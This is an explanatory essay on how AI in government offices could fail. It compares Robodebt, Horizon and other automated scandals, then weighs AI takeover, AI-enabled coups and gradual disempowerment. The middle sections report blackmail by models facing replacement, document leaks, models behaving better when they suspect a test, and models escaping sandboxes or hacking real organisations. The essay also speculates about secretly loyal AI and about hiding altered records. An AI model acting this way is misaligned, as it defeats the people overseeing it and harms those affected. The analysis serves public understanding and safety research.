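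The British case involved accounting software that made no decisions. The Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon system in branches across the country in 1999. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing. The self-employed sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to cover losses under their contracts, and many used their savings to do so. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of others for theft or false accounting. In court, the presumption that computers work properly counted against them. The Post Office's helpline had also told many of them that nobody else was having problems.

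| System | How it worked | People affected | First warning | When it stopped | Who stopped it | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Averaged yearly income and demanded repayment of the apparent difference | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | Government lawyers, late 2014 | November 2019 | The government, when it faced defeat in the Federal Court | A$751 million in refunds; remaining debts canceled; settlements of A$112 million (2020) and A$475 million (agreed in 2025) |
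| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Risk model chose claims to check; officials reclaimed whole allowances over small errors | About 40,000 parents recognized as victims by 2025 | Internal legal memo and ombudsman's report, 2017 | Full repayment demands in October 2019; risk model in 2020 | The highest administrative court, then the tax authority, under pressure from journalists and members of parliament | At least €30,000 for each recognized parent; the government resigned in January 2021 |
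| MiDAS, Michigan | Treated mismatched records and unanswered questionnaires as fraud | More than 20,000 falsely accused | Claimants and their lawyers; federal lawsuit in April 2015 | August 2015 | The state agency, after the lawsuit | About $21 million in refunds; $20 million settlement, approved in 2024 |
| Horizon, United Kingdom | Showed false shortfalls in branch accounts | More than 900 convicted; about 10,000 eligible for compensation | Sub-postmasters from 2000; *Computer Weekly* in 2009 | Prosecutions by 2015; the High Court ruled against the software in December 2019 | The Post Office, after lawyers and outside accountants raised doubts; then the High Court | Parliament quashed most convictions in 2024; more than £1 billion paid by mid-2025 |

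#### Why the decisions lasted

Many victims did not believe the decisions, and they complained, appealed and sometimes refused to pay. The decisions lasted because other people carried them out. Michigan employers deducted money from wages, and British juries convicted sub-postmasters based on printouts. These employers and jurors had good reason to trust an official demand or record, and none of them could check the software.

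Victims also faced the system one at a time. A sub-postmaster with a shortfall could not see that hundreds of others had one too, and many people assumed they had made a mistake themselves. Individual appeals did little to help other people. An Australian who won at the tribunal had her own debt canceled, but the government kept sending debt letters to others.

Managers had reasons to defend the systems. Robodebt was expected to bring large budget savings, and the Post Office wanted to protect confidence in its accounts. Senior Dutch officials kept information from parliament. Victims in Michigan sued in 2015, and the state fought the case until its Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages. The settlement was approved in 2024.

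People outside these agencies ended the practices, though. A benefit recipient with a legal aid lawyer brought the case that ended Robodebt. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept the Dutch scandal in public view, and 555 sub-postmasters won the High Court case over Horizon.

People challenging these systems often needed evidence from inside the agencies. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) compares challenges to government benefit systems by how much of the relevant evidence became available. It records that the challenges to Robodebt, the Dutch scandal and the main MiDAS case had full access and succeeded. A challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system had no access and failed. Access isn't always necessary, since California reversed mass lockouts of unemployment claimants without it. The comparison also doesn't prove that access caused the successes, because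 inquiries with the power to demand documents tend to come after a scandal is already large.

Failures like these can also make people less willing to accept the next system. The OECD identified public resistance as a potential challenge in almost half of the government AI projects it reviewed, and attributed some of the concern to earlier scandals. Levi's account would predict this, but the resistance came after the harm.

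#### What the cases can't tell us about misaligned AI

None of these systems had aims of its own. Robodebt applied a crude formula, and Horizon's faults were bugs. People chose the harsh rules, ignored the warnings and argued in court that the computer was right. Without those people, MiDAS and Robodebt would probably have ended much sooner.

A misaligned AI might or might not have such defenders. Managers could defend it in good faith if its wrong decisions saved money or pleased a minister, as some did with Robodebt, but they would have good reason to investigate if those decisions cost the agency money or embarrassed its leaders. A misaligned AI that understood this would have reason to make errors that suited its employers.

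The four systems were also easy to expose in one respect, because they kept making the same kind of mistake. Once lawyers had shown that averaging could not prove a debt, every debt that rested on it was in doubt. An AI that read each file separately could give a different, plausible reason every time, so winning one case would be little evidence that the others were wrong. These are also only the failures that came to light, and nobody knows how many wrong decisions with smaller or subtler errors are still in force, whether made by humans or machines. Human decisions are unreliable too. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of refusals of food aid in the United States are incorrect.

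Keeping Horizon's reputation intact took many people, including helpline staff, investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and a few of them spoke up. In 2013 a barrister who advised the Post Office warned it that an expert witness had failed to disclose known bugs. In 2015 Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. As in the Treasury payments dispute, outsiders learned of the problem partly from insiders, and offices staffed mainly by AI would have fewer human insiders.

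## Who would use this leverage, the AI systems or the people directing them?

Suppose a country's benefits agency runs mostly on AI, and rent support in three cities starts to arrive weeks late, shortly before an election. The AI systems may have slowed the payments for reasons of their own. A minister may have ordered the delay because those cities vote for the opposition. The delay may also be unplanned. If the agency rewards its systems for preventing fraud, they may be holding up payments to tenants with irregular incomes, and the three cities may have many such tenants.

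Researchers have worked out each of these explanations on the scale of a whole state. In AI takeover scenarios, misaligned systems act together against people. In scenarios of AI-enabled coups, a few leaders seize power with the help of obedient systems. In gradual disempowerment scenarios, people lose their influence over the state even if nobody sets out to take it.

### AI takeover: would separate systems act together?

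Karnofsky's argument from numbers assumed that AI systems would coordinate. The main reason to think they could is that so many would be alike. A large plot by human officials would need thousands of people with different upbringings and opinions, any of whom might tell a reporter. But advanced models are expensive to train and cheap to copy, so developers train a few and deploy them widely. US agencies already get many of their chatbots from the same few companies. If one of those models were misaligned, its copies probably would be too.

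No single developer supplies every government, so if one company's model tried to seize power, other companies' models might help stop it. But as Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes, they would give no protection if they sided with it.

Some AI safety researchers argue that AI systems would not even need to be on the same side to take power from people. Hernán Cortés broke off his conquest of the Aztec Empire to fight a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Francisco Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards while he was conquering Peru. Both conquests still succeeded. Rival AI systems might likewise struggle with one another and still leave people with no power.

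The analogy is loose because both conquerors had many local allies, and European diseases killed a large share of the people they fought. Also, unlike an army, an AI system can be switched off by a government, as long as the government knows which system to switch off and has another way to do the work.

A few misaligned models might also make a deal with each other, as human factions often do. One of them might do better by warning people instead, but officials would then have to judge whether the warning was true. If a tax agency's model and the payment system's model accused each other of diverting money, officials who no longer understood either system might not know which to believe.

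Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because a revolt can spread very quickly once the rebels see a chance of winning. Property that human allies might hold for the AIs would also be hard to spot, since on paper it would belong to people.

Karnofsky does not mention government offices at this point, but they could be useful to the AIs. Without having to stop anyone's payments, a system that ran a company register could obscure who controlled the property, and one that chose tax audits could avoid auditing the property's official owner.

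The best evidence for this account would be copies of one model misbehaving in the same way in separate offices without being told to, or covering up for one another, but the best-known experiments on misbehavior put one system at a time under pressure.

### How models behave under pressure

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in a job managing email at a fictional company. Each model could read all the company's messages and send its own without approval.

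In the main test, the researchers told the model that its goal was to serve American interests. The emails then revealed that the company was moving to a more global strategy, that an executive was about to replace the model with one that shared the new strategy, and that this executive was having an affair. The researchers removed other ways to prevent the replacement, for instance by making everyone who could overrule the executive unreachable. They ran the test 100 times with each model and counted how often it tried blackmail.

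The researchers then tested the two pressures separately. In one version, the model still faced replacement but had no goal that conflicted with the company's. In another, it did not face replacement, but a rival firm that shared its goal asked it for confidential military blueprints. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Blackmail, with a threat of replacement and a conflicting goal | Blackmail, with a threat of replacement only | Leaking blueprints, with a conflicting goal only |
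|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

With neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked the documents in a single run out of 100.

The setting was very artificial. Anthropic's researchers adjusted the story until two of the company's own models misbehaved often, and they left the models almost no honest way to reach their goals. Models generally preferred ethical options when they had them. At the time, Anthropic knew of no similar case in real use. Developers have since replaced these 2025 models.

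The experiments give a small demonstration of how copies can act alike. Each run used a separate copy that knew nothing about the others, yet 96 out of 100 copies of Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail. But when copies of the same model had the chance to leak blueprints, 57 did and 43 did not.

Governments regularly create the kind of conflict that Anthropic's researchers invented for their tests. When voters change their government, its agencies get new priorities. An AI system instructed to put cutting benefit fraud above everything else might learn that the new minister wants faster approvals and a different system to deliver them. The tests involved a company, so this is an inference, but they suggest that a system could act against an agency after an ordinary change of policy.

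Clear rules helped only partly. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its rate of blackmail fell from 96% to 37%. Claude Opus 4's goal also mattered. In the test with the blueprints, it leaked them in 84% of runs when its goal was to protect individual autonomy, but in only 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

#### Do models behave better when they suspect a test?

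Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real situation. It concluded that it was in a test in 64.8% of 500 runs and that the situation was real in 21.4%. It tried blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached a decision, so Anthropic treated this result with caution.

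If the result is right, a government could test a system thoroughly, see good behavior and still get different behavior once the system handled real claims. More recent models seem to suspect very often that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment.

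This makes a recent improvement hard to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic put models in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

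Some models have caused harm outside their tests. In July 2026, during an evaluation by the UK institute, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Anthropic later called this behavior severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

In four other cases, Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organizations during tests of their hacking skills, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* notes that several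 of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The four Claude incidents are weak evidence of an AI seeking power, because people had given the models hacking tasks. But they complicate the lesson of the blackmail experiment, in which Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it thought nothing was real. Testers in the four incidents had told the models that nothing was real, and the models still damaged real organizations. A benefits system that treated live claims as test data could do similar harm without any hostile aim.

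Training can improve behavior, at least in tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that after older Claude models were trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, their own misbehavior in one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. It also helped to train them on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases very similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. An agency that trained a model on its own exam questions might therefore learn little from the exam about how the model would behave in the job.

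### AI-enabled coups: what if the systems obey?

An obedient AI system can also be dangerous if it obeys the wrong person. In 2025 Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to run the offices and workers to keep the economy going. If AI systems could do all of this and were loyal to one person, that person would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

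In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson points out that a head of state can stage an "executive coup" by removing the checks on their own power, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. His main example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades. Mature democracies seem well protected against military coups, but he thinks they have recently looked less secure against executive ones.

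A leader attempting an executive coup needs supporters and officials to go along with each step, so he has to give them justifications they can accept. Davidson expects AI systems to need far less persuading.

Forethought's report describes a scenario in which a popular president announces that AI will run much of the executive branch and must put the president's directives first, with minimal checks on their legality. Some officials resign in protest, and loyal AI systems replace the staff. The courts, under pressure, let it continue. Forethought argues that even if the army never automated, a government with loyal AI could expand surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work.

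The loyalty could also be secret. A developer's chief executive, for example, might have AI systems trained to serve him while appearing to serve the law, and those systems might pass the same loyalty on to the models they help build. A tax office that bought such a model would have great difficulty telling it from an honest one.

A coup would not need every AI system to be loyal. Davidson suggests that one might succeed with a tenth of the forces on its side if the rest did nothing. In an office, doing nothing to resist usually means continuing to work, so an AI payment system that kept processing files during a constitutional crisis would in effect serve whoever controlled the agencies that certify payments.

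#### Officials as a brake

Schneier and Sanders (2025) apply this worry to government offices in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*. They compare civil servants to ballast, because having so many people who serve for so long makes it hard to change a government's course quickly. A president's order has little effect until thousands of people change what they do.

Schneier and Sanders write that if AI replaced government workers, future leaders could change the government's behavior "at the press of a button". A single change to a system's instructions could redirect welfare payments toward one group or turn regulators away from a particular company. They also point out that private developers could alter a model's biases without anyone in government noticing. They accept that a new government might use the same power to do what its voters want more quickly.

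Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) points out that officials and soldiers can refuse clearly unlawful orders, or carry them out so slowly that others have time to intervene. In South Korea in 2024, several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. The article argues that solving alignment would not remove the danger, since an AI that faithfully served a coup leader would be catastrophic.

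Human officials do not reliably prevent misuse of these systems, though. David Lebryk refused to stop certified payments at the US Treasury and then left his job. Jeremiah Schofield says that his office at Social Security refused to record living immigrants as dead, but the agency made the entries anyway. In Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, many officials helped enforce wrong decisions for years. Refusals did at least delay the people giving the orders, and they produced witnesses.

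It is also unclear whether leaders could rely on their AI systems. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states control people largely through threats, but leaders who replaced officials with AI systems might give up that control, because an AI system has no family or freedom to lose. AI would also leave many citizens without work and with a reason to be angry.

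Forethought's coup report says a coup carried out with secretly misaligned AI might succeed for a while, until the AI systems took power for themselves. Anthropic's blackmail tests give would-be autocrats some reason to hesitate, because models sometimes blackmailed people despite direct instructions not to. A system that does this can't be relied on to follow orders. But most of the models pursued the goal in their instructions very persistently.

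The report on coups concerns AI systems far more capable than those of 2025, but officials can misuse a government office with much simpler technology. In one case, officials used an ordinary database to enter false dates of death for more than 6,000 living immigrants. Evidence for this account would therefore include leaders taking personal control of an agency's AI, contracts that put a leader's instructions ahead of the law, and tests in which models carry out plainly unlawful orders from senior officials.

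### Gradual disempowerment: what if nobody plans it?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices, and serve as soldiers and police. If AI could replace people in these roles, governments would lose some of their reasons to care what people think, even if every law and election stayed the same. This could happen without a hostile AI or an ambitious leader.

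A government that lives on oil revenue needs less from its citizens, and many political scientists think such "rentier states" tend to be less accountable as a result. Kulveit and colleagues expect that taxes on AI profits could have a similar effect. A government that collects $80 of every $100 from people's wages and spending, and $20 from company profits, might see those figures reversed if AI took over most paid work. Ministers would still want votes, but they could lose far more revenue by alienating a few AI companies than by alienating most taxpayers.

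Norway is one exception. It found large amounts of oil and remained a democracy, probably in part because it already had strong institutions. Other established democracies could also remain democratic as AI advances. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, whereas advanced AI might replace people in all of those roles at once.

Governments also have to keep their soldiers and police willing to serve, and some of them will refuse to shoot protesters who could be their neighbors. A government with an automated force would not have to worry about this.

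People could also lose control of the law. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, have it draft them, and then rely on it to explain what they mean. They would still vote and sign the documents, but much of the substance would come from AI. Government offices would have reasons to take each step, because AI would be cheaper and faster and rival countries would be doing the same. Human involvement might come to look like a source of delay.

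*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares AI to the chancellors and secretaries of imperial courts, who decided which reports reached the ruler, drafted the ruler's replies, and ran the country while the ruler kept the throne. Using Robodebt as a modern example, the paper argues that the automated system shielded ministers from complaints, so the scheme continued long after a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under them. Ministers also had human reasons to ignore the warnings, so the software can explain only part of the delay.

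Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people have a smaller share of influence over the state but may live well, perhaps better than before. A tenant might get the right rent support within minutes from an office that no minister or voter could redirect. In the absolute case, people lose the ability to protect their basic interests. If the office cut the tenant's support, she would have no official to persuade, no politician who could change the rule and no other way to make the state respond.

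#### Would the people at the top lose power too?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson, who co-wrote the report on coups, agrees that states could stop caring about citizens whose work they no longer need. But he thinks that, without misalignment, power would end up with a small elite.

He asks how a few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies could lose control against their will, when truthful AI advisers would warn them of what was coming and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans losing power, with technical alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He also thinks that people could respond to a slow problem as it emerged, with help from AI.

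Defenders of the gradual account question whether an AI can be aligned to "the people in charge". A government's systems might serve the institution, such as the tax authority and its rules, rather than the minister who heads it. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king does not decide what people owe.

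But English kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed, and Parliament drove out James II. If leaders lost power to AI in the same way, the open struggle would look more like an AI takeover than a gradual process. Defenders of the gradual account also point out that leaders might accept a bad long-term bargain, such as great wealth and influence now in exchange for leaving their AI in charge later. A leader who refused might lose out to rivals who accepted.

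Davidson takes most seriously a version in which the AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. They might flatter people, for example, or hide bad news. He doubts that this state would last, because people would put huge numbers of AI systems to work on fixing it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), another critique, objects that these scenarios all assume that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence.

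Evidence for gradual disempowerment would be undramatic. Governments might draw less of their revenue from people's earnings, ministers might be unable to change how an agency treats claims, and officials might be unable to explain a decision without asking the system that made it. The loss of IRS staff who understood the agency's AI is a small step in that direction, though Congress or a new administration could reverse it by hiring.

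### Late payments, three explanations

The late payments in the three cities would leave different traces depending on their cause. The table is a rough guide to what investigators with full access might find.

| Cause | What the records would probably show | What would happen when officials objected |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | No instruction from any person, and similar delays elsewhere that help the same systems | The system would hide the delays or work around the correction |
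| AI-enabled coup | An order from a minister's office, or a recent change to the system's instructions | Leaders would defend the delays and remove the officials |
| Gradual disempowerment | A fraud target that every manager could justify | Managers would agree that the delays were a problem but keep the target |

An AI system secretly loyal to a person would be the hardest case to classify, because that person would benefit but the records would contain no order, just as in an AI takeover. The causes could also combine. A minister might order the fraud target for political reasons, and a misaligned system might then use it to hide its own actions.

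### An AI that can refuse

People who hold any of these three views would worry about a government that had dismissed the staff who could object, given every office the same model and left nobody outside to check it. Buying from several independent developers would help against a model's copies acting together and against a leader who controlled one developer. It would do less about gradual disempowerment, because AIs from several companies would replace officials just as thoroughly as AIs from one.

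The remedies for an AI takeover and a coup conflict over how obedient an AI should be. To prevent a takeover, people want systems that accept correction and do not act on their own views about what is best. To prevent a coup, they want systems that refuse unlawful orders, as Lebryk and the South Korean commanders did. Forethought favors training government AI to follow the law and not just its instructions.

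An AI system would need judgement to decide which orders to refuse. Suppose an official tells a payment system to hold all grants to a charity that has criticized the president. The order may be proper if investigators have found fraud, but otherwise it may be political punishment. The system would see only the order and perhaps a short explanation, while courts with lawyers on both sides can take weeks to settle such questions. If the system refused too readily, it could block a newly elected government's lawful policies, but if it trusted every explanation, it would not prevent abuses of power.

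A misaligned system could also claim to be acting on conscience when it sabotages work. A system can decline an order and still leave people in control if it tells a person why and hands over the work. In Anthropic's tests, models instead tried to blackmail the executive who planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 rarely leaked information when its goal was to put ethics first, and training on ethical advice reduced misbehavior. These results are encouraging because they suggest that better judgement and safer behavior may sometimes go together.

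Refusal also does more harm in a government office than on a battlefield. If a soldier refuses to fire, nobody is shot, but if the AI that pays pensions refuses to work, millions of people get no money. Refusal is safe only if the agency still has people who can take over the task, so an AI that can refuse is a poor substitute for the officials it replaced.

This disagreement became public in November 2026, when Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

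Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected as "absurd" the suggestion that he wanted people to give up their free will. Axios stood by its report. Amodei said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

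Davidson would probably find both positions too simple. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI could be a serious mistake. His view depends on knowing that the AI is well aligned, which is difficult when models often suspect they are being tested.

Amodei's line between tasks and governing is hard to draw in a benefits office. Working out one tenant's rent support looks like a task, but deciding which of a million claims seem suspicious, and how long each tenant must wait, looks more like governing, even though it is the same task repeated a million times.

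## Could a government take control back, and what would make that easier?

Government administration is mostly paperwork, so a government that found its AI systems working against it could switch off the servers, pay people by hand and annul any wrong decisions the systems had made. If anyone tried to prevent this, the government would have police and soldiers, while an AI system running a benefits office would have only its access to files and accounts.

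Governments could probably take back control of the AI systems they use today, because people still make most of the important decisions. This gets harder as offices lose the staff, records and alternative suppliers they would need to manage without AI.

### Does force decide the outcome?

Carl Shulman, who studies risks from advanced AI, thought readers of *What failure looks like*, Christiano's post about automated systems failing together, were missing how such scenarios end. He argued in the comments that by then any effective army would be robotic, and that AI systems in conflict with people would control a military force humanity could not overcome.

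Shulman made his point to explain the danger, but it also supports the objection. If a takeover ends with AI systems in control of armed force, AI systems that control only tax and benefits offices have not taken over.

Christiano agreed that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant by influence, but he expected things to go wrong before a robot army could beat a united humanity, because "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". He also worried that talk of war would make unity look like a solution, when he saw it as a stopgap. He stood by his picture of the end, in which military leaders issue an order that nobody carries out.

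Armies depend on offices for pay, fuel contracts and personnel records, so an AI that controlled those offices could cause them trouble, though the trouble might take a long time to matter. During the US government shutdown of 2018–19, about 42,000 members of the Coast Guard missed a paycheck and kept working.

Other countries could also help or hinder a government's recovery, though takeover stories tend to leave them out. A government that had lost control of its offices might get help from an ally whose systems still worked, or a rival might take the opportunity to attack it. Shulman imagined a world in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems stayed under human control. The involvement of other countries would make any takeover plan less certain to succeed, but rivalry could also make recovery harder. The United States and China already compete fiercely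 over chips and AI research, and leaders who feared falling behind a rival might hesitate to switch off a useful system.

### What a shutdown would leave behind

An agency that switches off an AI system does not get back the staff who used to make its decisions. If the agency no longer trusted a million of the AI's past decisions, and an officer needed half an hour to redo each one, the work would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 300 people. An agency that had kept only 50 trained officers would need about six years.

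The agency could instead annul all one million decisions at once. That would be quick, but it would also cancel the correct ones, and most claimants would still need money for rent.

False records can also outlast the system that created them. If an AI had put false death entries like Leonard Johnson's into a central register, shutting down the AI would not correct the copies that banks, employers and other agencies already held. Officials would also have to work out which entries were false.

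Disrupting government offices might help the AI even if the government later regained control of all of them. In the kind of crisis Christiano describes, officials busy paying pensions by hand would have less time to notice what other AI systems were doing to power stations or military networks. In that case, the disruption would need to last only a few days.

### When would the loss be permanent?

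*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence over the future and every realistic means of regaining it. On this view, a government that loses control of an office for a month is not permanently disempowered. Handing work to AI does not by itself amount to disempowerment either, because people may still have the right to decide, other ways to do the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

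Sienicki and Sienicki use H for the influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1. They use Q for the probability that people avoid a permanent loss once a dangerous process has begun. They don't offer a way to measure either, but the distinction is useful because one can rise while the other falls.

An agency can have little influence over daily decisions and still be able to take control back. Suppose that in one country AI decides every benefit claim, but the agency keeps trained officers, clean records and a second supplier. People there could take the work back. In another country an official signs every decision, but nobody in the office could decide a claim without the AI's draft. The second country appears more cautious, but it would find recovery much harder.

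Shulman doubted that a partial loss of control would last. He expected people to reverse most of the damage if they still had fairly well-aligned AI to help, and to lose control almost completely if they could no longer reverse it. If he is right, a government's ability to recover matters more than how much work it has delegated to AI.

### Running a government without its computers

No government has had to take its offices back from a hostile AI, but some have had to run them without their usual computer systems after a cyberattack.

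In April 2022 a criminal group attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry with ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays. The government refused to pay, and in May the new president declared a national emergency. People had to work out their taxes by hand and pay at a bank, and customs officials went back to paper while goods piled up. The treasury told civil servants that its automatic payment system was down and they would have to request their salaries by email or on paper. Many teachers received the wrong amount or nothing. Restoring the main tax and customs systems took about two months. At the end of May, a second attack hit the fund that runs the public hospitals, and their staff also had to use paper.

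Hackney Council in London, which pays Housing Benefit, suffered a similar attack in October 2020. The attackers encrypted 440,000 files. New benefit claims and changes to existing ones piled up, and people could not complete house purchases because the council could not search its property records. According to Britain's data protection regulator, some services were not back to normal until 2022.

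Both governments kept operating, which supports the objection that offices can return to manual work. But each still had its staff, knew it was under attack, and could get outside help. Even so, recovery took months in Costa Rica and more than a year for some of Hackney's services.

After a ransomware attack, an organization with a good backup can restore its records. Backups would help less if a hostile AI had quietly altered records for 18 months, because every recent backup would contain the false entries too. The agency would have to go back to a copy from before the changes and re-enter a year and a half of births, house sales and payments. Recovery would be faster if the agency knew which entries were false. Estonia renewed most of its flawed identity cards within five months partly because it knew exactly which cards had the problem.

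### What happened when agencies had to drop Anthropic?

On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months because its military platforms already relied on the technology, according to PBS.

The effects depended on how each agency had used Claude. The table's entries for civilian agencies come from FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, and the Pentagon's entry comes from Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

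| Agency | Use of Claude | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Roughly 100 engineers used it to write code | They switched to OpenAI's and Google's tools, and a spokesman said the move had gone easily |
| State Department | One of several models behind an internal chatbot with thousands of users | Removed Claude and kept the chatbot |
| NASA | One chatbot on trial and another planned | No clear replacement |
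| Office of Personnel Management | Early trial for summaries, drafting and decision support | Stopped almost at once |
| Health and Human Services | Department-wide access | Disabled access, told divisions to identify alternatives and waited for guidance |
| Pentagon | Classified work, including the Maven Smart System | About 90% moved by mid-September |

Even the easy switches had drawbacks. When the State Department moved its chatbot to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the chatbot had information only up to May 2024, according to TechRadar.

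The Pentagon took much longer to remove Claude, a little over seven months. According to Scientific American, staff must remove each connection to the model separately, and any replacement has to pass strict security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relaying a BBC report, wrote in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. It had missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of several systems.

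On March 26 a federal judge paused the president's directive, and the General Services Administration, a civilian agency, announced that it would restore Anthropic's products to its purchasing lists and chatbot (GSA, 2026). In August the same court ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

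The Federal Communications Commission placed orders for Claude in May and July, but in September the Pentagon still classed Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a separate law, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). An appeals court upheld that designation on September 25, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

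This was a fairly easy test of recovery. Claude did not resist, rival companies had similar products ready, and officials used Claude mostly for analysis, drafting and code. No agency had to recheck past decisions about benefits or tax. Even so, one large department needed seven months, and a court stopped the wider ban within four weeks. A government that suspected a model of sabotage could face a similar lawsuit from a developer who believed the model was safe. Judges would then want evidence of sabotage, and a careful AI might have left very little.

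### Can anyone find every copy?

A government can sometimes get a model switched off everywhere. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government placed the models under export controls (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). A developer can do this when customers reach the model through servers it controls or through its partners. But if benefits offices relied on such a model, they would all lose it at once.

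Nobody has a similar switch for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee examined American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report warned that removing them would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

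The committees wrote of years and billions of dollars only when describing the replacement of foreign technology that had already spread widely, such as Huawei's network equipment. A congressional intelligence committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The committees said that replacing AI models can take months of work.

They worry more about whether a government can find the models at all. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without telling anyone where it came from, so government offices may not know they have a model that needs to be removed. US agencies have a milder form of this problem with American models. The Treasury's public inventory did not mention Claude, although its engineers were using it, and the Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude in its cybersecurity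 center through another company's product.

### Which safeguards would help?

Taking back control is easier if a government prepares for it while its systems still work. Six safeguards are common in law or policy proposals, and each would help against some of the ways an AI could misuse an office.

#### Human approval and appeal

European Union law relies heavily on people to check automated decisions. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. National laws can allow them if they protect the people affected. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about a German credit agency, that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Similar reasoning could apply to an AI's recommendation if a benefits officer relies heavily on it.

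The EU's AI Act requires that someone with suitable training and authority be able to understand the limits of a "high-risk" system, override it and stop it. High-risk uses include deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions. Public bodies will have until August 2030 to bring many of their older systems into line. The list of high-risk uses leaves out most routine work by tax authorities, so it generally does not cover choosing whom to audit.

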